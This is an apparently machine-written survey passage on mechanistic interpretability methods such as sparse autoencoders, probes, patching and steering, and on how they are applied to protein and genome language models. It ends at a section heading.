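# Mechanistic interpretability as a research tool in biology, neuroscience, linguistics and other sciences

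## What mechanistic interpretability is and what other sciences want from it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers look for the internal representations and computations that cause the network's behaviour and try to describe them in terms a person can follow. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, where the machine code can be inspected but the source code is missing. The field began with networks that classify images and moved on to language models, and much of its early work appeared on blogs and forums. Its main motive was AI safety. Biologists, neuroscientists, linguists and social scientists have since begun to apply the same methods to models trained on their own material, hoping to learn about proteins,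 brains or texts as well as about the models.

### What is inside a trained network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. An input, such as a sentence or a photograph, enters as a list of numbers. A layer multiplies these numbers by a table of adjustable weights, adds a constant to each result and then applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The new list goes to the next layer, and the last layer gives the prediction, such as the next word of the sentence or the probability that the photograph shows a dog.

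For each input, a layer computes a list of numbers called its activation, and each position in the list is a neuron. An activation of two numbers is a point on a plane, with one axis for each neuron. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of axes, but the geometry is the same, and much of mechanistic interpretability consists of finding meaningful directions in this space.

The weights start out random. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. When the data are broad and the task is to predict missing or next items, the result is a foundation model, which other people reuse for many tasks. A protein language model, for example, learns to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences.

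People can train a neural network without understanding how the result works. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not know what mechanisms it produces. A test score measures how often a network answers correctly, not how it reaches its answers, and its method can be strange. One of their examples is a small network that learned modular addition (addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2). The network learned a strategy that uses Fourier transforms, which express numbers as combinations of waves, whereas a person would add and carry. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect. Image models tend to recognise an elephant by the texture of its hide more than by its shape. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as knowing enough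 about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it.

### Probes, and why single neurons disappoint

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier or regression that tests whether a chosen property can be predicted from a network's activations. To test whether a layer encodes that a word is a noun, for example, a researcher labels a set of words, runs each one through the network, records the activation at that layer, and trains the probe to predict the label from the activation alone. If the probe also succeeds on words outside the training set, the layer carries the information. A linear probe's weights also give a direction in activation space associated with "noun". Language researchers were using probes long before anyone called the practice mechanistic.

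A probe needs labels, so it can only find what the researcher already had in mind. This is a serious restriction for a scientist who hopes that a model has learned something new. Another approach is to check which inputs activate each neuron. This sometimes works well in image networks, where some neurons respond cleanly to curves, but it mostly fails in language models. *An intuitive explanation of sparse autoencoders* describes one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

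### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one recognisable property of the input. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of any feature it overlaps with, which researchers call interference.

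Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, even though the features can then interfere with one another. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them, and they varied how often each feature occurred. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The network could store more features when they were rare because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere.

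The nonlinear step matters as much as the rarity of the features. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider two features stored in a single dimension. The best linear read-out leaves half the variance of each unexplained, however rare the features are, whereas a ReLU read-out approaches perfect recovery as they become rarer. This is possible because the two features can point in opposite directions. Positive values then belong to the first and negative values to the second, and recovery fails only when both are present.

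It is less certain how far this applies to large networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. Shi and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons also arise when features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neuron axes, so finding such neurons does not settle the question.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds more features than neurons, standard statistical tools for finding structure in data, such as principal component analysis, cannot recover all of them, because they never return more directions than there are dimensions. Researchers therefore turned to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It builds on sparse coding, an older idea with roots in neuroscience.

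An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ of $D$ numbers into a list $z$ of $M$ feature values, where $M$ may be much larger than $D$. The decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The $W$s are tables of weights and the $b$s are constant offsets. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give the classic training loss:

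$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature values multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. A larger $\lambda$ pushes more feature values to zero. A common variant, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty, keeps the $K$ largest values in each $z$, and sets the rest to zero.

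*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of superposition small enough to work by hand. A layer with two neurons represents three features, the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. Each feature has a direction: (1, 0) for red, (−1/2, √3/2) for green and (−1/2, −√3/2) for blue. These are arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, and the activation for a colour is the sum of the arrows, each scaled by the amount present. A dark red, with red at 1/3 alone, gives (1/3, 0). A salmon with red at 1 and green and blue both at 2/3 gives the same activation, because equal amounts of the three arrows cancel out, so the activation alone cannot distinguish the two colours. But if no more than two of the three features are ever present together, the salmon cannot occur, and every activation corresponds to exactly one colour.

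An SAE can use these three arrows as both its encoder and decoder weights, with all offsets at zero. For the activation (1/3, 0), the encoder takes the dot product with each arrow and gets 1/3, −1/6 and −1/6. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving only red at 1/3, and the decoder returns (1/3, 0), a perfect reconstruction. The salmon reading would reconstruct the activation equally well, but its feature values add up to 7/3 instead of 1/3, so its sparsity penalty is seven times as large. The penalty therefore favors the dark red reading. A top-k SAE with $K = 1$ reaches the same answer by keeping only the largest value.

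Mixtures are harder to recover. When red and green are both 1, the activation is (1/2, √3/2), and the encoder computes 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The right two features are active, but each at half its true strength. Shi and colleagues describe the same shrinkage in trained toy models, where suppressing interference also reduces the values that should be kept. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove their theorems for the easier goal of recovering which features are present, without their strengths. When the feature directions are well spread, they guarantee this with high probability as long as the expected number of active features is at most on the order of $d/\log n$, for $d$ neurons and $n$ features.

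In a real network, nobody knows the arrows beforehand, so training must find them from the activations alone. The features it finds have no names. Usually the researcher collects the inputs on which a feature is most active and looks for what they have in common, or has a language model propose a description and then checks how well it predicts the feature's activity on other inputs. Early SAEs on a small language model yielded features with descriptions such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". The procedure can mislead. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which human annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions in the language model BERT, depending on which data set the example texts came from.

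The reconstruction is also imperfect. When researchers at OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE of 16 million features, the model's performance fell to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. Researchers also still dispute whether SAE features are the right units for describing a network.

### Decodable is not the same as used

A probe or an SAE can establish that a property is decodable, meaning that it can be read off the activations, but this does not show that the network relies on it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give examples from both brains and networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. In human vision, the category of an object is decodable across broad parts of the visual system, yet only some of those representations predict how people go on to categorise what they see. Language models encode linguistic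 properties that their training task does not require, and a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a property matters for the model's behaviour. An activation is a transformation of the input, so it retains much of the information about the input whether or not any later layer uses it. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probes should be used only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network are causally linked to a concept.

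Attribution scores how much a feature or component contributed to a particular output. Many attribution methods use gradients. They compute how fast the output would change if the component changed by a tiny amount, then extrapolate from that rate. This takes little compute, since one pass through the network can score a great many components, but the approximation is sometimes bad. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some gradient-based methods produce attributions that do not depend on the model they are meant to explain.

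A causal intervention directly tests whether the output depends on an internal activation. The researcher changes the activation during a run and observes the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. Activation patching replaces a component's value with its value from a different input. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate patching with two prompts, which ask for the capitals of France and Italy. If copying an activation from the Italian run into the French one moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Patching cannot detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer must be a city. It also needs a new run of the network for every component, so researchers often use attribution first to shortlist components.

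Steering means raising or lowering a feature while the model runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in one of its chatbots, which then worked the bridge into its responses. Scientists can use steering to check whether a feature is labelled correctly, because turning up a feature that stands for a property should produce more of that property in the output.

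Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, meaning the job it does. Even a clean intervention can establish relevance without establishing the role. In their example, silencing a certain song region of a zebra finch's brain stops the song at once, but permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits, so it cannot show that the region itself produces the song. A similar problem arises in language models, where later components partly compensate for one that a researcher has removed, by an amount that varies with the input. To identify a component's role, the researcher has to state the operation it supposedly performs and predict which other quantities should change under an intervention and which should stay the same.

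Doing this for several components and the connections between them yields a circuit, a set of connected internal components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a much-cited 2023 example, Wang and colleagues traced how a small language model finds the indirect object of a clause to a group of interacting attention heads, the components that move information from one word position to another. Researchers usually start from a task that the network performs, treat the network as a graph, use patching to discard the parts that make no difference, and then test guesses about what each remaining part does. A good circuit should reproduce the full network's behaviour, contain nothing superfluous and omit nothing important. Miller and colleagues found that circuits can approximate a network's average behaviour on a task well but its behaviour on individual inputs badly.

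### What researchers in other fields want

The review by Sharkey and colleagues makes the fullest case for using these methods outside computer science. Its 29 authors work at AI companies, universities and independent research groups. They argue that if an AI system outperforms the tools people have designed for a scientific field, it probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know, and that studying its representations could reveal it. Training a network on a data set and then interpreting the network to learn about the data is called microscope AI. Peng and colleagues make a similar case for SAEs in the social and health sciences. Across other fields, researchers want four things from mechanistic interpretability.

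Some scientists want to extract knowledge from a model trained on their own data. Cooper and colleagues, for example, examined an image network that predicted protein expression in immune cells and identified features of cell shape that nobody had linked to that expression before. The weak point of this approach is the inference from good predictions to hidden knowledge. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, object that interpretability research interprets the model and not the world, and that a model can predict well without having captured the mechanism that generated its data. Hu and colleagues accept this gap and conclude more narrowly that a mechanism found in a model is a source of precise hypotheses, which then need evidence from outside the model. Elhage and colleagues note a practical difficulty, which is that if AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor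 from Google DeepMind, had found some important chemical structure, people might not at first understand it. The most valuable discoveries may be ones that annotators have no name for.

Neuroscientists and linguists have another aim, to study a model as a stand-in for a brain or a speaker. A neuroscientist can switch off any single unit of an image network and show it the same picture as many times as she likes, which is impossible with a living visual system. Sharkey and colleagues consider this degree of access and control unprecedented in the study of minds. But similar performance does not guarantee similar processing, as the examples of the elephants and the clock-face arithmetic show, so researchers need separate evidence that the model resembles the brain.

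A third group uses a model's features to measure texts or images and has little interest in the model itself. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, picked out the features that predicted how much engagement a headline drew, and turned each into a plain-language hypothesis. Researchers can then label the headlines for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE, so the result can still be valid if the feature is unreliable. Peng and colleagues argue that the value of SAEs lies in finding concepts that nobody specified in advance. For concepts already known, simpler tools do at least as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found that across 113 text-classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE features did not beat classifiers trained on the model's raw activations. Peng and colleagues explain that an SAE's reconstruction cannot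 add information about the text and can only lose it.

The remaining use is to check whether a prediction rests on real signal or on an artefact. Sharkey and colleagues mention an image model that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Peng and colleagues see the same danger in medicine, where researchers have repeatedly caught accurate models relying on spurious features, which are hard to spot in free text such as clinical notes. The objection that interpretability concerns the model and not the world has little force against this use, because the researcher needs to know about the model.

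## Finding known and unknown biology in protein and genome models

Protein language models are a good place to try to extract scientific knowledge from a network, because biologists can check much of what comes out. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists have recorded which residues bind a metal, which sit at an enzyme's active site, and which belong to a domain, a unit of structure that recurs in many proteins. Many of these records are in Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt database. Researchers can compare them with the residues on which a feature fires, whereas they usually interpret a chatbot's features by reading examples.

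The models train on sequences without any of these records. ESM-2, the protein language model in most of the early studies, learned to fill in hidden residues, about 15% of each sequence, from the ones that remained. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other across related species, so a model can pick up something about shape without being given a structure. Researchers saw signs of this before they used SAEs. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, reports that up to 63% of the strongest attention links in such models join residues that are close together in the folded protein, against 1.3% by chance. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) cites evidence that protein language models mainly store these co-evolutionary patterns and have not learned the physics of folding. If so,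 any new biology inside them is most likely to be a pattern that evolution has preserved and nobody has yet noticed.

### From activations to labelled features

Much of the later work is modelled on Simon and Zou's procedure. They ran five million protein sequences through the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters and six layers of 320 neurons. They recorded the activation of every residue after each layer and trained SAEs on each layer separately, with 10,240 features, or 32 for every neuron. For each layer they trained 20 SAEs with different settings and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot. This is a sensible way to choose, but it biases the features towards known biology.

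The next step was to match features with annotations. Simon and Zou counted a feature as "on" at a residue when its value passed a threshold, and compared the result with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. Precision is the share of "on" residues that carry the annotation. Recall would normally be the share of annotated residues at which the feature is on, but this penalises a feature that is more specific than the annotation. One feature, for example, fires on just two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of residues long. It never fired in the wrong place, yet its recall was 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore counted recall by domain, so that a domain counts as found if the feature fires anywhere inside it, and this feature's recall rose to 1.0. They combined the two numbers in the usual way:

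$$F_1 = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A feature counted as interpretable if its $F_1$ score with some concept was above 0.5 in each of two sets of 25,000 proteins.

By this standard, the SAEs yielded up to 2,548 interpretable features per layer, covering up to 143 concepts, while individual neurons yielded at most 46, covering 15 concepts. The difference in feature counts is partly due to size, since each SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. The counts amount to about 25% of SAE features and 14% of neurons. The number of concepts is a better comparison, although a larger dictionary also has more chances to match a concept. The adjusted recall is also generous. A high score shows that a feature reliably marks some spot in a kind of domain and seldom fires elsewhere, but not that it represents the domain.

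The features often make finer distinctions than the database. Three features fired on different parts of the binding site of kinases, the enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. One fired on a helix and strand just before the catalytic loop, and the other two fired close to the loop itself. In another group, all three features matched a class of barrel-shaped receptors in bacterial membranes. One fired almost exclusively on that class ($F_1$ of 0.998), while the other two also fired on other kinds of barrels and scored 0.793 and 0.611.

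Swiss-Prot concepts labelled fewer than a fifth of the features, so Simon and Zou had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 of them from 40 example proteins each. When Claude used its descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the features, the median correlation with the true values was 0.72. But Claude also had the proteins' database entries, so it could have done well by recognising a protein's family. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) raise the related objection that such descriptions depend on what scientists have already written about the proteins.

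### How many features have a meaning?

The share of features that count as interpretable depends heavily on the standard. Setlur and colleagues studied the same small ESM-2 model but asked whether the local shape of the protein predicts where a feature fires. For the 21-residue window around each residue, they computed 44 numbers from the protein's AlphaFold structure, including how sharply the chain bends and twists and how many contacts it makes. They trained a classifier for each feature to predict its firing positions from these numbers. They then shuffled the positions within each protein 100 times to measure how well the classifier would score by chance, and corrected for the number of features tested. In the last layer, 94.5% of features passed. With residue-by-residue labels from InterPro, a collection of protein databases, 67.7% passed.

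The 94.5% figure is the share of features that geometry predicts better than chance, and Setlur and colleagues note that their test does not measure how strong the predictions are. A typical feature fires on about 1% of the residues in a protein, so a random classifier scores close to 0.01 on their measure, and a modest improvement is enough for significance. The 44 numbers also include a rough count of the amino acids in the window, so some of the apparent effect of geometry may come from amino acid composition. The method is most useful for separating features that share a database label. For instance, it can show that two features inside the same domain respond to different local shapes.

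Whatever standard researchers use to label features, they need to know how many labels would appear even if the model had learned nothing. Simon and Zou tested this by shuffling the weights of ESM-2, which destroys what it learned, and repeating the whole procedure. None of the resulting features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds matched individual amino acids. A feature for glycine can come straight from the input, because even a scrambled network gives glycine a different activation from alanine, and an SAE will find the difference. The features for binding sites and domains, however, depend on training.

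Another control compares the trained dictionary with an untrained one on the same model. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose chat model, to predict protein structures from its own activations and then to answer questions about the proteins. Reportedly, 13.7% of the features in their trained dictionary received a biological label, against 1.1% in an untrained one. The directions in an untrained dictionary are arbitrary, so the 1.1% estimates how often the matching procedure assigns a label by chance. If the chance rate is the same in the trained dictionary, about one label in twelve is spurious and the rest reflect real structure in the activations. That structure might come from the protein sequence itself rather than from the model's training, and only a control like Simon and Zou's scrambled model can test this. The comparison also doesn't show whether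 the remaining 86% of features are noise or real patterns with no name in the databases.

It is also possible that some of the model's knowledge does not lie along single directions, which are all that an SAE can find. *Weird features in protein LLMs*, a LessWrong post, describes how the protein language model ESM-C represents long alpha helices, the spiral segments common in proteins. Every seventh residue has a distinct representation, and the model seems to represent the helix with this repeating pattern rather than with any single direction. An SAE could split the pattern into several features, none of which corresponds to "helix".

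### Families and functions

The peer-reviewed paper *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that ESM-2 represents a protein with a mixture of generic features and features specific to one protein family. The family-specific features may be less useful for discovery, because a feature that fires only in one family may just identify that family, which biologists can already do by searching for similar sequences.

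Adams and colleagues also used the features as inputs to linear probes that predicted whether a protein tolerates heat or where in the cell it ends up, and then inspected the features with the largest weights. Some corresponded to parts of the sequence that biologists already knew to influence the property. Others had no known connection with it, and Adams and colleagues suggest that these may point to unknown mechanisms. A probe on SAE features is easier to inspect than one on raw activations because each weight belongs to a feature that a person can look up. But the probe still finds only correlations, so a feature that marks a family of heat-loving bacteria would predict heat tolerance without contributing to it.

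In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs, and a variant called a transcoder, to the activations for each residue and to a single list of numbers summarizing the whole protein. Many of the protein-level features were tightly associated with terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do, from its broadest terms to its narrowest. The features most often encoded protein family and certain functions, including several metabolic processes, according to MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*. Gujral told the university that looking inside the models might teach biologists new biology "at some point", when the models are much more powerful.

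### A dictionary for 6.8 billion proteins

The largest effort so far comes from Biohub, a non-profit biomedical research organisation, which released the protein language model ESMC in May 2026 (Biohub, 2026). ESMC was trained on about 2.8 billion sequences, and its biggest version has 6 billion parameters, about 750 times as many as the model in *InterPLM*. Biohub trained SAEs on every layer and focused on one at layer 60 of 80. This SAE has 16,384 features and keeps only the 64 with the largest activations at each residue. Biohub used it to build the ESM Atlas, which covers 6.8 billion proteins and groups them into 7.7 million clusters by the similarity of their features.

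The dictionary size, which researchers choose, affects which concepts appear. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* explains that a single feature in a small dictionary might fire on every metal-binding site, whereas a larger dictionary may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops, and neither gives the true list of concepts in the model. Before comparing proteins, Biohub also divides each feature's value by the largest observed for that feature and multiplies it by $\log(N/f)$, where $N$ is the number of proteins in a reference database and $f$ is the number in which the feature fires. A feature present in one protein in a thousand thus gets about ten times the weight of one present in half of them. This weighting keeps features that fire almost everywhere from dominating the comparison.

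AI agents wrote the feature labels. Yoo's *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a set of slides on Biohub's preprint of the same name, describes a cycle in which agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 propose a description and check it against held-out Swiss-Prot proteins. Each label includes a summary, an account of where the feature fires, and some example proteins. One entry in *ESMC SAE Features* describes acidic stretches of 20 to 50 residues in membrane proteins, usually next to a segment that crosses the membrane, with the viral protein Vpu as an example. Describing complex machinery takes several features. On the kinase CAMK1, for example, Yoo shows separate features firing on the loop that holds the phosphate donor and on the loop that switches the enzyme on.

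All 16,384 features in the ESMC dictionary have a label, compared with fewer than a fifth of those in *InterPLM*. Having a label is weak evidence that a feature is meaningful, because an agent can write one for any feature. A better test is how well the label predicts the feature's behaviour on proteins that the agent has not used.

### Predicting what an enzyme does

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), by an outside group, tests whether the labelled features are useful for predicting the reaction that a microbial enzyme catalyses. Biochemists classify reactions with a four-part code, and the test used the first three parts, which gave 161 possible answers. The group reduced each of 4,868 enzymes from Swiss-Prot to a list of its 64 strongest features and trained a simple linear classifier on four-fifths of the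 enzymes. The classifier was right for 78.9% of the remaining fifth. Copying the code of the best match from BLASTp, the standard tool for finding the most similar known sequence, scored 80.5%. When the classifier was also given the strengths of the features, its accuracy rose to 85.6%.

The features help most where BLASTp finds no relative in the training set, as happened for 123 of the 974 test proteins. For these, the classifier's top five predictions included the right answer 62.1% of the time. In a harder test, Hu, Cheng and colleagues removed a whole subclass of enzymes from training and predicted only which of the seven broadest categories each enzyme belonged to. Predictions from the features were right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for predictions from runs of three amino acids and about 14% for guessing. This is better evidence that the features carry information about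 function, because the classifier could not rely on members of the same subclass.

Hu, Cheng and colleagues' accuracy figures are inconsistent, though. They report a top-five accuracy of 88.5% for the whole test set, but when they split the test proteins by similarity to the training set, the group accuracies average about 70%, weighted by group size. In the same breakdown, BLASTp beats the features in every group for which it finds a match. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, even if the result for proteins without relatives holds up.

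Lu and colleagues point out that a large share of the proteins in the usual benchmarks have a close relative in the training data, so a model can score well by recall alone. On their overall measure, RumiFold scored 0.683 and GO-GPT v2, an earlier predictor of Gene Ontology terms, scored 0.666. On proteins that shared less than half their sequence with any training protein, RumiFold scored 0.508 and GO-GPT v2 scored 0.511.

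In practice, the features help explain the classifier's predictions. For hydrolases, enzymes that cut molecules using water, the most informative feature is labeled as the arrangement of three residues that does the cutting in many of them. For oxidoreductases, which move electrons, it is labeled as the fold that binds a common electron carrier. Both features show that the classifier uses sensible evidence, but biochemists already knew that these structures were important.

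### Missing labels and new biology

When a feature activates on a protein that lacks the expected annotation, either the feature is wrong or the database is incomplete. Simon and Zou looked into some of these cases, including a feature that marks a single residue in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. Every protein that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot except one, and that protein's InterPro entry did mention the motif. They found the same for a domain of protein-cutting enzymes. In both cases the feature was right, and Swiss-Prot was missing a label that another database already had.

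In another case, a feature fires next to the sites where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Most of the proteins that activate it have no annotated binding site, so Simon and Zou transferred the positions from a protein with annotated sites. They present the result as a proposal that needs further validation.

*Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* describes an automatic pipeline that proposed at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by shape. The pipeline also analysed metagenomic proteins, whose sequences come from environmental samples and often from organisms that nobody has studied. Of 10,240 features, 615 marked consistently similar structures in these proteins, which allowed the pipeline to match at least 8,077 of the proteins to ones that biologists have characterised. A match is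 a good clue to a protein's function but doesn't prove it, because proteins with the same shape can do different jobs.

There is plenty of room for such proposals. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that identifying a short motif by experiment is slow, and that by 2025 the main database of such motifs in complex organisms had only about 350 entries. An unlabelled feature may therefore represent a real motif that has not been catalogued, or it may be an artefact, and checking the databases cannot show which.

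Biohub makes a stronger claim for the ESM Atlas, that it shows connections missing from existing databases, including evolutionary links between gene-editing enzymes in distant branches of life. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) gives the example that the Atlas groups Fanzor proteins, found in animals, fungi and other complex organisms, with TnpB proteins from bacteria, although their sequences have little in common. Biologists already knew that Fanzor and TnpB are related, so this is also a rediscovery, though a hard one. It shows that the features can connect proteins whose sequences have drifted far apart, which gives some reason to study the groupings that nobody has examined.

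Hu, Cheng and colleagues searched the Atlas for unknown enzymes and listed 169,859 clusters of poorly characterised proteins as candidates. They chose these by looking for enzyme-related keywords among the known domains in each cluster, without using their classifier. No one has yet tested the candidates in a laboratory.

Biohub announced impressive laboratory results for a different part of the release. Its researchers used ESMFold2, a structure predictor built on ESMC, to design small proteins to bind five targets in cancer and immunology. Between 36% and 88% of the compact designs bound their targets, as did 15% to 29% of those based on antibodies. The design method adjusts a candidate sequence step by step to improve the predicted binding, and it does not use the SAE features. The experiments are therefore good evidence that ESMC contains accurate information about how proteins fit together,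 but not that any feature's label is correct or that the unlabelled features represent real biology.

### Genomes and disease variants

Researchers have applied the same procedure to DNA. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained SAEs on one layer of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's language model of genome sequences. In a draft post, Goodfire claims to have found a wide range of features for sophisticated biological concepts and to have validated many of them. Because the company helped produce these results, a test by an outside group is especially valuable.

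*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, includes one such test. A prophage is DNA that a virus has inserted into its bacterial host's genome, and the Evo 2 team reported a feature that marks prophages across bacteria and archaea. Researchers ran the model and its SAE on every genome in the benchmark's test set. The feature fired cleanly on the prophage regions in some genomes, but in others it gave a noisy signal throughout or fired in unrelated places. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the feature averaged 0.636 and a neural network classifier built on Evo 2 averaged 0.680.

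This is a respectable score for a feature that was not trained to find prophages. But the label "prophage feature" describes its behaviour much better in some genomes than in others, which shows the risk of naming a feature from its best examples. The classifier's higher score means that Evo 2 contains information about prophages that this feature does not capture.

Much of the medical interest in genome models concerns variants, the small differences between people's genomes. Most are harmless, and doctors often cannot tell whether a rare one causes disease. Goodfire has worked on this problem with the Mayo Clinic. A model trained on genomes from many species could help, because a change that almost never survives evolution is probably harmful. The model's features might also show why.

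*GOLF* shows how this works for a single protein, myocilin, some variants of which cause glaucoma. It passes the protein's variants through ESM-2 and an existing SAE, then trains a linear model to predict from the SAE features how harmful each single-residue change is. It uses the fitted weights to pick out the features associated with harm and locates them on the normal protein. However, the harm scores come from EVE, another model that learns from evolutionary sequences, so the features explain what ESM-2 and EVE have in common. Whether they explain disease depends on how accurate EVE's scores are, which only patients' diagnoses or laboratory measurements can establish.

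### Steering as a design tool

If a feature controls a property, engineers could turn up the feature to design proteins with more of that property. This kind of steering is harder in protein models than in chatbots. A researcher can hold a chatbot's feature at a high value through a whole response, but protein features seldom stay active along the whole chain, so the researcher has to change the feature locally and see whether the effect spreads.

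Simon and Zou measured this using collagen, a protein with glycine at every third position. They had found three features that activate on these regularly spaced glycines. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with a glycine near the start and a hidden residue three places later, then increased the features' activation only at the glycine. The predicted probability of glycine rose at the hidden position as well. In longer sequences, the effect extended to several more repeats, weakening with each one.

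They ran the same experiment with the layer's best detectors of glycine in general, three features with $F_1$ scores of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.86. Raising these changed the prediction only at the position of the intervention, whereas raising features for a more specific pattern also affected the rest of the chain. How well a feature detects a property is therefore a poor guide to how much control it gives over that property. Liu, Lei and colleagues argue that steering is unreliable because individual SAE features often mix several concepts, so turning one up changes more than its label implies. They propose ProtSAE, a variant that uses biological knowledge during training to keep the concepts apart.

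Simon and Zou acknowledge that glycine repeats are a demonstration and not a useful product. Designers care more about shape. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the method to the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, which supplies the input to ESMFold, a structure predictor. Steering a feature in ESM-2 can therefore change the structure that ESMFold predicts, and researchers can measure that change directly. Setlur and colleagues instead removed features they had linked to local geometry. The model's predictions of which residues touch each other shifted in the direction the labels implied, which is causal evidence for the labels within the model.

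Each of these experiments measures its outcome with another prediction. A steered model can produce a sequence that ESMFold predicts will fold as intended but that is unstable in a test tube. Simon and Zou point out that it is much harder to confirm that steering changed a protein as intended, without disturbing its other properties, than to judge whether a chatbot has changed the subject.

Antibody engineering has so far used the features more as a guide to which residues matter. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studied nanobodies, small antibody fragments that need to survive heat to be useful as drugs. The researchers first trained a model to predict melting temperatures, then trained an SAE on its activations for 100,000 nanobody sequences. The features recovered known causes of stability and pointed to other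 residues that may stabilise the molecule. The researchers note that the features are not independent of the measured temperatures, because the model had already learned from them. An engineer can test each suggested residue by changing it and measuring the melting temperature again.

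## Tracing computations in protein and single-cell models

Researchers trace circuits in a protein model to learn which earlier features make a later one fire, and how the model's prediction changes when they remove a feature. A dictionary of labelled features does not provide this information. For example, a feature for the catalytic loop of kinases might combine simpler features for single amino acids, and it might or might not influence the model's guess about a hidden residue. A circuit also gives biologists more to test than a label does, because it implies that some mutations should disturb the prediction and others should not.

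### How ESM-2 predicts contacts

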